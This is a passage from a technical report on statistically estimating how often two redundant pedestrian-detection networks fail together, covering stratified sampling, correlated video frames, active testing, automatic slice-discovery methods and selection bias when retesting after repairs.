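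The true rate can be positive even when the count is zero. If n inputs produce no joint failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 inputs. Multiplied by daytime's weight of 0.9, that limit becomes 270 joint failures per million encounters, nearly as many as fog contributes. An assessor who reported that the pair "never failed together by day" and concentrated on fog might be ignoring about a third of all joint failures. Lowering the limit on daytime's contribution to below 30 per million would take about 90,000 daytime images without a joint failure.

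BMW's framework estimates the failure rate from x failures in n runs as (x + 1)/(n + 2) instead of x/n. This is the expected rate after seeing the data, if every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. For a sensor with no failures in 1,000 runs, it gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, which the framework's example misprints as 0.01%. The estimate is never zero, so a test without failures isn't treated as proof of perfection, and 10,000 failure-free daytime images would contribute 90 per million to the overall estimate. But the formula gives only a central estimate, so a safety argument also needs an upper limit on the failure rate.

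### How many strata to use

The correction for zeros can greatly inflate the estimate when there are many strata. Suppose 10,000 failure-free tests cover 100 equally common strata, with 100 tests in each. BMW's formula gives every stratum a rate of 1/102, so the overall estimate is about 1%. The same 10,000 tests in a single stratum give 0.01%. Adding up separate upper limits also inflates the result. If the assessor split daytime into ten equally common parts with 1,000 failure-free tests each, the ten limits would add up to 2,700 per million instead of 270.

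Too few strata also waste tests, because hard and easy inputs stay mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, sorted academic questions into strata by how much a small model's repeated answers disagreed, then used the strata to estimate a larger model's accuracy. Five strata worked best, with an average squared error 83.7% as large as that of random sampling, compared with 88.5% for two strata and 85.5% for eight.

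Liu, Zou and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 100 labels had to cover 40 strata and 30 of the strata received two labels each. Halving the number of strata reduced the error.

Both studies measured errors that were far more common than joint failures, so five strata may already be too many for some tests. To check, the assessor can calculate the expected number of joint failures in each stratum, assuming the networks fail independently within it. If that number is well below one, splitting the stratum further will mostly produce strata with no joint failures. The assessor can instead merge it with a neighbouring stratum of similar difficulty, provided the merged sample keeps the mix of inputs found in use.

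Partial pooling is a compromise between merging strata and keeping them apart. It moves each stratum's rate towards the average of a group of related strata, and further when the stratum has little data. Suppose 40 of the fog images come from school entrances, and both networks miss the pedestrian in 20 of them. The raw rate is 50%, compared with 30% for fog as a whole. A pooled estimate might give the fog average the weight of 60 more images, which gives (20 + 18)/(40 + 60) = 38%. With 400 images and 200 joint failures, it would be 47%. In practice, a statistical model sets this weight based on how much the related strata differ.

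The assessor should pool only strata that are hard for similar reasons. If the test had 10 fog images with 3 joint failures, pooling them with driving in general at the same strength would put the estimated fog rate at about 4%, compared with a raw rate of 30%. Pooling the beta factor is no safer, since it rises from 2% by day to 60% in fog. If a stratum's raw rate is much higher than its pooled rate, the assessor should report both, since the difference may be the first sign of a shared weakness.

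### Video frames and repeated drives

The formulas assume independent test inputs, but frames from one video are not independent. When Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much data is needed to validate a car, they assumed that images are strongly correlated when the car has moved less than a metre and nearly independent after 10 metres. They presented this as a rough assumption, not a measurement. Frames 10 metres apart may show different views of the road, but they have the same weather and often the same pedestrians.

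Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect. If each cluster contains m inputs whose results have correlation r, then n inputs provide only as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. Suppose the 1,000 fog images were really 50 frames from each of 20 encounters, and joint failure had a correlation of 0.8 within an encounter. They would be worth about 25 independent images, and the margin for the rate in fog would be 18 percentage points instead of 2.8.

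The same problem affects zero counts. If 10,000 failure-free frames came from 200 encounters, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.5% of encounters, not the 0.03% calculated from the number of frames.

It is best to score each encounter once, as a joint failure if neither network has detected the pedestrian by the last moment when braking would prevent a collision. This also avoids counting a joint failure when both networks miss the pedestrian for a few early frames but one detects them in time.

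Encounters from one drive still share a road, a camera and the weather. If the 1,000 fog encounters came from 20 drives with 50 encounters each, even a correlation of 0.05 within a drive would make them only as informative as about 290 independent encounters. The assessor can account for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test results and recalculates the estimate. Each draw must take whole drives rather than single images. With only three or four foggy drives, the assessor can't reliably estimate how other foggy days would differ without recording more of them.

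### Errors in the exposure weights

The weights are also estimates, and those of the rarest strata can matter most. If fog made up 0.2% of encounters instead of 0.1%, the overall joint failure rate would be 1,050 per million instead of 750, and the test results would not reveal the error.

When the weights come from M independent logged encounters, they add about

Σ w_s (j_s − J)² / M

to the variance of J. A log of 20,000 encounters would contain about 20 in fog, and would raise the standard error from 137 to 153 per million. A log of 2,000 would contain about two, and would raise it to 254. Past that point, more logging improves the estimate faster than more testing does. It is also cheap, because nobody has to check what the networks detected. Fog comes in whole days, however, so the number of foggy days in the log is a better guide to the weight's precision than the number of encounters.

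Bias is a more serious problem than random error. If the logging cars count pedestrians with a detector like A, which misses half of those in fog, fog's estimated weight will be about 0.05% and its estimated contribution to joint failure will be halved. To correct this, the assessor can divide each stratum's count by the detector's success rate there, which the test has already measured.

### Active testing

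Within a stratum, every image has the same chance of selection. Active testing gives each image its own chance, usually higher where a model that takes little compute predicts a failure, and then corrects for the unequal chances. An image with half the average chance of selection counts twice in the result.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made this practical for large models. To test how well a larger model classified text, they used a smaller model to choose which texts to label. They showed the smaller model a few labelled examples at the start and did not update it afterwards. The error of the resulting estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%.

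One combination of model and dataset performed poorly, which Berrada and colleagues traced to many wrong labels. They also devised a way to estimate the error from a single test run, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

Unequal selection chances can make the estimate unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose an image looks so easy that it has a hundredth of the average chance of selection, but both detectors miss the pedestrian in it. In a test with 1,000 labels, that image would count 100 times and add 10 percentage points to the estimated joint failure rate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect by making a small share of the selections uniformly at random. If that share is 10%, no image can count more than ten times.

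Liu, Liu and colleagues found that individual reweighting didn't beat random sampling when models wrote out full answers. The smaller model was often confident where the larger one was not, and the weights magnified those disagreements. They switched to strata, the five groups of questions described earlier, and added a constant to the allocation rule so that strata with high apparent confidence still received labels.

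The savings they and others report over random sampling, or over sampling without difficulty strata, vary widely:

| Source | What people had to label | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | Short texts to classify | 32% lower error in the median case |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Answers to academic and visual questions | 15% to 28% fewer labels, 22.9% on average |
| Liu, Zou and colleagues | Preferences between AI answers | 7% to 38% lower squared error from strata alone |
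| *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* | Images | Up to tenfold gain in efficiency |

All four estimated the average performance of single models, not joint failure. Pairs of reliable detectors may benefit more from stratification than most of these figures would imply, because their failures are so concentrated. In the four-stratum example, random sampling would need about 40,000 images to match the precision of the stratified test with 19,000.

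Ashouritaklimi and colleagues further reduce the need for human labels by having an automatic labeller process every image. For a car, this could be a large offline system that also sees later frames. Suppose that, according to its labels, both detectors fail on 0.060% of a million encounters. People check a sample and find that its true joint failure rate is 0.015 percentage points higher than the rate from the automatic labels for the same sample. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.075%.

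The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the automatic labels are poor, but its precision depends on how accurate they are. With the best setting, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate from human labels and the corresponding one from automatic labels. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance. If the offline system misses the same pedestrians as the two channels, those joint failures appear only in the human-labelled sample, and the correction does little to reduce the variance where the assessor most needs it to.

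Using automatic scores to correct an estimate helps little if the same scores already define the strata. After Liu, Zou and colleagues divided answers into ten strata by score, even the best possible linear correction based on that score reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%.

These studies mostly measure how close an estimate comes to the result of labelling a whole fixed collection, and by that standard labelling everything leaves no error. But a safety argument concerns future encounters, so the standard error of 137 per million would remain even if the 19,000 images in the example were the entire collection and people had checked every one.

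## Searching automatically for slices where channels fail together

Strata only cover conditions that somebody thought of and that the data includes. A car's logs usually include the weather and the time of day, but rarely whether a pedestrian had an open umbrella. Suppose two networks both miss the same quarter of people with umbrellas. In a test divided into day, night, heavy rain and fog, those failures are spread across several strata and raise the joint failure rate a little in each. The overall estimate is still right on average, but the developer doesn't learn what to fix, and nobody can foresee that the rate will climb in a city where it drizzles all winter.

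Even recorded conditions can combine in ways that nobody checks. If the data have 20 attributes with five possible values each, there are 142,500 ways to choose three attributes and a value for each.

Slice discovery methods automate the search for groups of images on which a model does badly. Each method needs a description of every image and, usually, a score for the model's error on it. Most were built to find the errors of one model, but an assessor can apply them to joint failures by setting the score to 1 when the channels fail together and 0 otherwise. The search should use only the discovery set, because failure rates measured on the same data used to find the slices tend to be too high.

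### Recorded attributes

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder. It starts with slices that have one condition, such as "night", and adds conditions one at a time. For each slice, it compares the average loss inside with the average loss on all other data:

effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

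By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size reaches a user-set threshold and a significance test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance. It gives priority to slices with few conditions and many examples.

An effect-size threshold can exclude important slices when failures are rare. In the earlier four-stratum example, dense fog has an effect size of 0.92 and heavy rain only 0.13, even though heavy rain accounts for a quarter of all joint failures. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in some of their experiments. If joint failures outside the slice are negligible, that threshold excludes every slice where the pair fails together on less than about 7% of its images.

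The two effect sizes count each image in proportion to how often its stratum occurs in driving. Without that correction, rain would look even less important, and even safer than average, because the test contains so much fog that the joint failure rate is 1.9% outside heavy rain, compared with 1% in it. The assessor can make the correction by weighting each image by its stratum's exposure weight divided by the number of images in the stratum. Searching each stratum separately also works, but it splits up slices that occur in several strata, such as umbrellas.

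Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, combine failure rate and size into one score:

score = α × (slice's failure rate / overall failure rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all images / images in slice − 1)

The first part rewards a high failure rate, the second penalises a small slice, and α balances the two. SliceLine returns only slices with a score above zero. The pseudocode's default α is 0.5, at which no slice can qualify, because the penalty is always at least as large as the reward. For example, a slice that fails at ten times the average rate can hold at most a tenth of the images, or it would contain more failures than the whole test. With exposure weights, dense fog in the four-stratum example qualifies only if α is above 0.71, and heavy rain only if it is above 0.81.

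SliceLine is fast because it can rule out many slices without examining them. Adding a condition to a slice never adds images or joint failures. If "night in rain" contains 5 joint failures and the assessor requires at least 50 images in a slice, no narrower slice can have a joint failure rate above 10%. If the search has already found enough slices that score higher than this allows, it can skip all the narrower ones. Sagadeeva and Boehm use such limits to guarantee that the search finds the highest-scoring slices.

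Slice Finder gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't search within a slice it has already reported. If it reported dense fog, it would never test the school entrances in fog where, in the earlier example, the pair missed 20 of 40 pedestrians.

Attribute searches are easy to adapt to redundant networks, although someone still has to record the attributes. For example, the Python library Sliceline takes a table of attributes and a list of errors, and the list can contain the joint failures.

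### Clusters of similar images

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Similar images tend to get similar embeddings, so clustering the embeddings can group images of pedestrians carrying umbrellas even if nobody has labelled the umbrellas.

GEORGE reduces a model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the examples within each class, according to *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). Another early method, Spotlight, looks for a dense region of embeddings where the loss is high.

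Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*, uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices. Each slice has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, along with its own frequencies of true labels and predictions. The fitting program repeatedly estimates how likely each image is to belong to each slice, then updates the slices to match. The probability that an image belongs to a slice is proportional to

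P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ

The error weight γ controls how much the model's errors influence the grouping. For a redundant pair, the assessor can replace the part in square brackets with the probability of the joint result ("both missed" or "at least one detected").

Suppose an image is equally similar to two slices of the same size. The two channels fail together on 30% of the images in the first slice and 1% of those in the second.

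| Error weight γ | Chance of joining the first slice if both networks missed | Chance if at least one detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 97% | 41% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 3% |

With a weight of zero, the networks' results have no influence on the slices, and a few joint failures can go unnoticed in a large cluster of similar-looking streets. With a weight of 10, the first slice collects nearly all the joint failures in the area and few of the successes. Its joint failure rate is then far higher than that of the conditions it is supposed to represent, and its images may have little in common.

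*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler method, PlaneSpot. It reduces the model's own embeddings to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

For two detectors with the same detection threshold, the natural third dimension is the higher of their confidence scores, because both miss the pedestrian only when the higher score is below the threshold. Using this score also lets the search include near misses, which helps when a test has only 40 joint failures.

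*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* presents MCSD, a method that connects each image to its nearest neighbours. It then selects a fixed share of the images, favouring those with high losses and many connections to each other. MCSD works with any loss, so joint failure can be used as the loss without changing the method.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test images by which training images most affect the model's loss on them, to find errors with the same cause. For two networks trained on the same images, an assessor could combine both sets of influences and look for joint failures that come from the same gap in the training data. Adapting the method this way would take more work than replacing a loss function.

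### Descriptions that a person can check

A cluster of street scenes is useful only once someone works out what the scenes have in common, so newer methods start with attributes described in words. *HiBug2* uses a language model to propose attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, then to tag every image with them. It combines up to three attributes in its main experiments, drops combinations with fewer than 10 images, and keeps a narrower slice only if the model being tested does worse on it than on the broader ones.

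For cars and pedestrians in KITTI, this produced between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors. The worst-performing tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors. The overlap was 73% for models that estimate human poses, but only 31% for image classifiers. Detectors therefore seem to perform poorly in much the same conditions. This doesn't establish that they miss the same pedestrians, because the study ranked slices by how accurately the detectors placed their boxes.

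The list of possible slices depends on the images and tags, not on the model, so an assessor can generate the list once and then calculate A's misses, B's misses and joint failures for every slice.

Tags can't easily express relationships. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show whether a person or a parked car is in the way. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some come from a language model's general knowledge of what makes the task hard, and others from captions of the test images. A second model then scores how well each object fits each description, and the method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

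To adapt the method, the assessor would record, for each annotated pedestrian, whether both networks missed that person. Working with single objects matters in crowded scenes. For the description "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were correct when Zhang and colleagues scored each face, but only six when they scored whole images.

GH-ESD measures the trend in errors as the steepest slope in any group of images with similar scores. A group can contain as few as five images, so a single joint failure could make its slope very steep. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version based on rank correlation, which performed about as well and is probably safer for rare failures.

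CB-SLICE relies on a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as "dark clothing" and then bases its answer only on them. Konforti and colleagues take the examples that the model got wrong and cluster them by the concepts behind the errors. An assessor could cluster joint failures in the same way, but would also need to count successes to estimate the joint failure rate. If all the networks missed the same twelve people pushing bicycles, for example, the assessor would still need to know how many such people at least one network detected.

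Most detectors aren't concept bottleneck models, so the assessor would have to train one. The explanations would then apply to that model's errors, which may differ from those of the channels in the car.

### Searching for joint failures directly

None of the methods described here targets joint failure directly. Slice Finder has a variant for comparing two models, but it searches for slices where the second does worse than the first. When both networks miss a pedestrian, the difference between their losses is zero, so joint failures don't show up in the comparison. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) also compares two systems, but to predict where a new version of a language-model system will do worse than the old one.

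Searching for each network's weak slices separately and keeping those that appear on both lists can completely miss a slice where the networks often fail together. Suppose that, for the pair that each miss 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, 40 of them jointly, 500 of the pedestrians are pushing bicycles. If each network misses 10 of these 500, its failure rate in the slice is 2%, the same as its overall rate, so the slice doesn't stand out in either search. But if both networks miss the same 10 people, the joint failure rate is 2% in the slice and 0.3% elsewhere, and the slice accounts for a quarter of all joint failures with only 5% of the pedestrians.

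Both lists can also include a slice where the networks never fail together. Low sun might dazzle the two cameras at different moments, so each network could miss a fifth of the pedestrians in low sun without any joint failures. Comparing the lists does find conditions that are very hard for both networks, but a direct search finds those too.

### What the search should maximise

An assessor can rank joint slices by their joint failure rate, by its excess over the product of the two networks' failure rates within the slice, or by their contribution to the overall rate. In this illustrative example, each score puts a different slice first:

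| Pedestrians in the slice | Exposure weight | A misses | B misses | Joint failure rate | Excess | Contribution per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost fully hidden by another person | 0.02% | 90% | 90% | **82%** | 1 point | 164 |
| Carrying an open umbrella | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 25% | **16 points** | 250 |
| Stepping out between parked cars | 5% | 8% | 8% | 1.2% | 0.6 points | **600** |

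The right score depends on what the developer can change. People who are almost fully hidden have the highest joint failure rate, but the networks fail together on them hardly more often than independence would predict, so slowing down near crowds may help more than changing a network. Umbrellas have the largest excess over that prediction, which suggests a shared weakness that different training data might remove. Parked cars account for the most joint failures because drivers encounter them so often, so an assessor who wants to reduce the overall rate should start there.

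Each score also needs limits on slice size. If the search maximises the joint failure rate, a single image that both networks missed scores 100%. If it maximises the contribution, the best slice is always the whole test set, because removing images can never add joint failures. The excess is highest, at 25 points, when both networks miss exactly the same half of the images in a slice. A search could reach this by combining 20 images that both networks missed with 20 unrelated images that both got right.

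The first and third scores fit SliceLine and similar tools easily, because these scores are calculated by adding up joint failures. The excess depends on both networks' failure rates in the whole slice, so it has no value for a single image. The assessor can instead search for slices with high joint failure rates, using a low threshold, and then calculate the excess for each slice found. The low threshold would keep the slice of people pushing bicycles, where the joint failure rate is only 2% but nearly all of that is excess.

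### How often searches find known slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's weaknesses, so researchers usually test search methods by planting some. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. Some of the planted slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others broke a pattern that the model had learned to rely on. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

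These tests commonly use precision at ten, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. The measure helps show whether a person could recognise the slice. But the planted slice could contain a thousand images, so a high score on ten doesn't mean the search found the slice's boundaries.

SpotCheck, a benchmark by Plumb and colleagues, also measures how much of each weakness a method finds. They generated simple images of shapes and trained 100 networks to detect squares. They mislabelled certain kinds of training image to give each network one to three blind spots, where it nearly always failed. A cluster returned by a method belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the cluster's images come from that blind spot. The method finds a blind spot if the clusters belonging to it together cover at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the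 share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned clusters that belong to no blind spot.

Plumb and colleagues then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large image collection, with blind spots such as "elephants with people". They lowered both 80% requirements to 50% because the task was harder. The table also gives the precision at ten for rare slices that *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reports for the benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues. The Barlow method uses decision trees.

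| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs | Precision at ten, rare slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | not tested |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 53% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 18% |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | not tested | 61% |

Even the best method in the COCO test missed more than half of the blind spots in photographs. The low false discovery rates also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the rates exclude every network in which a method found no blind spots. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate a false discovery rate for photographs, because the networks in that test may have had weaknesses beyond the planted ones.

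Discovery rates fell and false discoveries became more common as the number of blind spots rose from one to three. The methods often merged several blind spots into one cluster. A pair of detectors may well have several joint weaknesses, and a cluster that mixed umbrellas with bicycles would be hard to name or fix. Most methods were also worse at finding blind spots defined by more conditions, which tend to be rarer.

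The ranking of methods changes with the benchmark. PlaneSpot did best in both of Plumb and colleagues' tests but came last on the rare slices. Konforti and colleagues tested several methods on concept bottleneck models for four datasets, each with two known error slices. Spotlight's average precision at ten never exceeded 0.20, while Domino's ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and CB-SLICE's from 0.78 to 1.00. CB-SLICE had an advantage because it had access to the concepts.

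Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark closer to a car's task, using real mistakes by four object detectors. On the 21 detection slices that experts defined, GH-ESD reached a precision at ten of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. By a language model's judgment, GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the experts' slices, and 74% of the descriptions were relevant to at least one slice. HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71% of the slices, and 36% of the combinations were relevant.

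These results are probably too optimistic for joint failure. Zhang and colleagues collected objects on which any of the detectors had failed, and there are many more of those than objects on which all of them failed. They also replaced the predictions outside the 21 slices with correct answers, which removed the scattered errors that complicate a real search. The blind spots in SpotCheck are also unusually obvious, because the networks failed almost every time inside them and about 1% of the time elsewhere. Two reliable detectors might both miss only a quarter of the people with umbrellas, and a search would have to find that fainter pattern in a handful of joint failures.

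### Settings that change the result

A search can find a slice only if its embedding separates that slice from other images. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, embeddings from outside networks raised precision at ten by nearly 15 percentage points compared with the tested model's own. If A completely misses a pedestrian, its embedding of the scene may resemble that of an empty street. But Plumb and colleagues found that the performance of methods using the model's own embedding depended less on which visual features defined the blind spot. An assessor could therefore run the search once with an outside network's embedding and once with the two channels' embeddings joined.

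All the methods that Plumb and colleagues tested had more trouble finding blind spots defined by an object's position in the image. This could matter for pedestrian detection, for example if both networks tend to miss people at the edge of the image.

The number of clusters matters too. Too few clusters put umbrellas and bicycles together, while too many break a real slice into fragments with one or two joint failures each. Wang and colleagues note that users have little basis for choosing the number, and offer a version that keeps splitting clusters until it finds one with low enough accuracy and enough images, or until the clusters become too small. Konforti and colleagues suggest increasing the number until the fit stops improving. In their test on pairs of handwritten digits, the fit stopped improving at between 5 and 10 slices.

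A minimum slice size prevents the search from returning many tiny groups, but it can also exclude the slice that matters. SliceLine's default minimum is 32 images or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. A test of 10,000 images with the same mix as ordinary driving might contain only 10 from dense fog, below the minimum of 100. In the stratified test of 19,000 images, the minimum would be 190, so the 1,000 fog images would qualify but the 40 from school entrances in fog would not. *HiBug2*'s minimum of 10 images would keep those 40, along with many more groups that look dangerous by chance.

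Plumb and colleagues found that two minimum sizes for Spotlight gave nearly the same average discovery rate but revealed different kinds of blind spot. There may be no single best setting for a network with both broad and narrow weaknesses, so it makes sense to run the search with several settings and collect all the candidates. Each candidate then needs enough images in the estimation set to check it.

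### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that two detectors share one serious weakness nobody knows about. The assessor runs a search that would find such a weakness 48% of the time, as PlaneSpot did on photographs. Even if the search never gives a false alarm, finding nothing only lowers the probability to 34%.

Running a second method helps, but the assessor can't multiply the two miss rates to get the combined rate. PlaneSpot missed 52% of the blind spots in photographs and Domino 62%, so together they would miss 32% if their misses were independent. They probably aren't, because both methods do poorly on some of the same kinds of blind spot. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give a false sense of security, and they recommend also testing on representative data with accurate labels.

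An assessor can measure how well a search works on the actual test data by planting weak slices in it. Chung and colleagues did this by choosing random slices and flipping the labels of about half the examples in each. For a pair of detectors, the assessor could choose a recognisable group, such as people with backpacks, change the results so that both networks appear to miss a quarter of them, and then run the search without the backpack tag. If the search recovers only 20 of 50 planted groups, finding nothing in the unaltered data is weak evidence that the networks have no shared weakness. Plumb and colleagues caution that natural weaknesses may differ from planted ones, so a search that recovers most planted groups may still miss natural ones.

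A search also can't find joint failures in conditions that the discovery set doesn't contain. *HiBug2* tries to predict error-prone slices outside that set by taking a known one and replacing one of its tags with a similar tag, or by asking a language model which combinations of tags might cause errors. For one object detector, performance was 65% lower on the slices predicted by the first method and 18% lower on those predicted by the second. An assessor could use these predictions to decide which images to collect, then run both networks on those images and count the joint failures.

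## How choosing slices from the data biases the estimate

A search returns the slices on which the networks did worst in one test. Some of those slices are dangerous and others did badly only by chance, and the failure rates from the search don't show which is which. Most of the resulting errors make a slice look worse than it is, but retesting after a repair makes the networks look safer than they are.

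### The worst of many slices

Suppose testers divide 10,000 images into 200 slices of 50, and two networks fail together at a true rate of 2% in every slice. The slices are equally dangerous, so any difference between their results is due to chance. The probability of exactly k joint failures in one slice is

C(50, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 50. This gives 36.42% for no failures, 37.16% for one, 18.58% for two and 6.07% for three, which leaves 1.78% for four or more. All 200 slices stay below four with probability (1 − 0.0178)^200, or about 3%. So in 97% of tests the worst slice has at least four joint failures, a measured rate of 8% or more. Five or more failures have a probability of only 0.32% in a single slice, but the same calculation gives 47% for the worst of 200. On average, the worst slice shows 9.1%, which is 4.6 times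 the true rate.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the most extreme result in a group is usually partly due to chance. The exaggeration grows as failures become rarer. If the true rate were 0.4% everywhere, as for the pair with 40 joint misses in 10,000 images, there would still be a 97% chance that at least one of the 200 slices of 50 images had two or more joint misses, which is at least ten times the true rate. Larger slices reduce the exaggeration. With 500 images in each slice and a true rate of 2%, the worst of the 200 would typically show about 4%.

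Drug developers face the same problem when they search a failed trial for patients who benefited. *Inference on Selected Subgroups in Clinical Trials* (Guo and He, 2021) describes MONET1, a trial of a lung cancer drug that showed no overall benefit but looked promising among East Asian patients (p = 0.02). The company ran a second trial on that subgroup, which failed to confirm the effect.

### Slices that leave out the successes

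Chance inflation shrinks as slices grow, but a slice can also leave out part of the group it appears to represent, and more data doesn't fix that. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians wear backpacks, and both networks miss the same 4 of them, a joint failure rate of 0.4%, which is also the rate for everyone else. A clustering method that rewards high failure rates might group those 4 with 4 similar backpack wearers whom the networks detected. The joint failure rate in that cluster is 50%, and because everyone in it wears a backpack, an assessor could easily conclude that the networks often fail together on people with backpacks.

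This cluster's contribution to the overall rate is still correct, because 8 in 10,000 people times 50% is 0.04%, exactly what backpack wearers contribute. But if the assessor multiplies 50% by the 10% exposure weight of all backpack wearers, the result is 125 times too high.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw such wrong conclusions. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli. The discovery methods Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices, and the researchers added 20 sets of randomly chosen misses as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these slices, 20 images at a time, and described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly. Three students saw each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

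The researchers then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description and found at least 15 images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Only 51% were correct: 73% of those based on Domino's slices, 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's and 35% of those based on the random misses. With so few descriptions, only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant.

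Descriptions that fitted their slices well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two discovery methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a group, even when the network does no worse on the group as a whole. The three students also often disagreed, all giving the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two methods.

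Later work makes it easier to include the successes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which turns a short written criterion into a question and has a language model answer it for every item in a text dataset. Labelling 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. SemSlicer identified all seven slices on which the tested classifiers did significantly worse, with one false alarm.

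SemSlicer's labelling errors tend to hide weaknesses, because wrongly included items pull a slice's score towards the average. A classifier of toxic comments scored 93.5% overall and 82.8% on comments that human workers had labelled as referring to homosexuality. On SemSlicer's version of that slice it scored 87.8%, so the gap shrank by nearly half.

Zhang and colleagues' method counts successes too, because it checks whether errors become more common as objects fit a description better. This check rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. It can also reject the backpack slice, provided the data include the 996 wearers whom at least one network detected.

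### Slices chosen for one network's failures

Many assessors will have slices that someone found earlier by searching only for network A's failures. The table gives the average results for two networks that each miss 2% of pedestrians and share a fifth of their misses, again assuming that 200 slices of 50 images each are equally dangerous.

| | True rate | In the slice with the most misses by A | In the slice with the most joint misses |
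|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 2% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| B misses | 2% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Both miss | 0.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Share of A's misses that B also misses | 20% | 20% | 74% |

Searching for A's misses inflates both A's miss rate and the joint miss rate by a factor of 4.6, because B still has a 20% chance of missing each extra input that A misses. B's miss rate rises only through these shared misses. If the networks failed independently, B's rate would stay at 2%, but the joint rate would still be 4.6 times too high.

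The beta factor for A, in the last row, stays correct when the search ignores B's results. Searching directly for joint misses is better for finding shared weaknesses, but it raises the measured beta factor from 20% to 74% even though no slice has an unusual weakness. An assessor who finds slices that way shouldn't use the same images to estimate how often B fails when A does.

### Retesting after a repair

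Developers usually respond to a bad slice by retraining the networks and repeating the test. Suppose the slice had 4 joint failures in 50 images, and its true rate was 2% both before and after retraining. The new networks won't fail on exactly the same images as the old ones. If the correlation between the old and new pairs' joint failures is 0.5, the retrained pair will have 2.5 joint failures on average. The measured rate would then drop from 8% to 5%, and retraining would seem to have removed more than a third of the joint failures.

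The drop can be larger if the failing images, or other frames from the same drives, go into the training data. The networks may then learn those particular pedestrians and detect all of them, but still miss similar people elsewhere. In both cases the measured rate falls by more than the true rate.

Zhang and colleagues avoided training on the test images. They found that detectors had trouble with bicycles partly hidden by a person, so they used that description to select images from a separate training set and gave them more weight. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary extra training on bicycle images. More training alone would therefore have accounted for 1.4 points of the 6.4-point gain.

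To measure an improvement fairly, testers should run the old and new networks on the same fresh images. Once developers act on the results, those images become another discovery set, so a project that expects three rounds of repair needs three reserved sets.

### Choosing the boundaries

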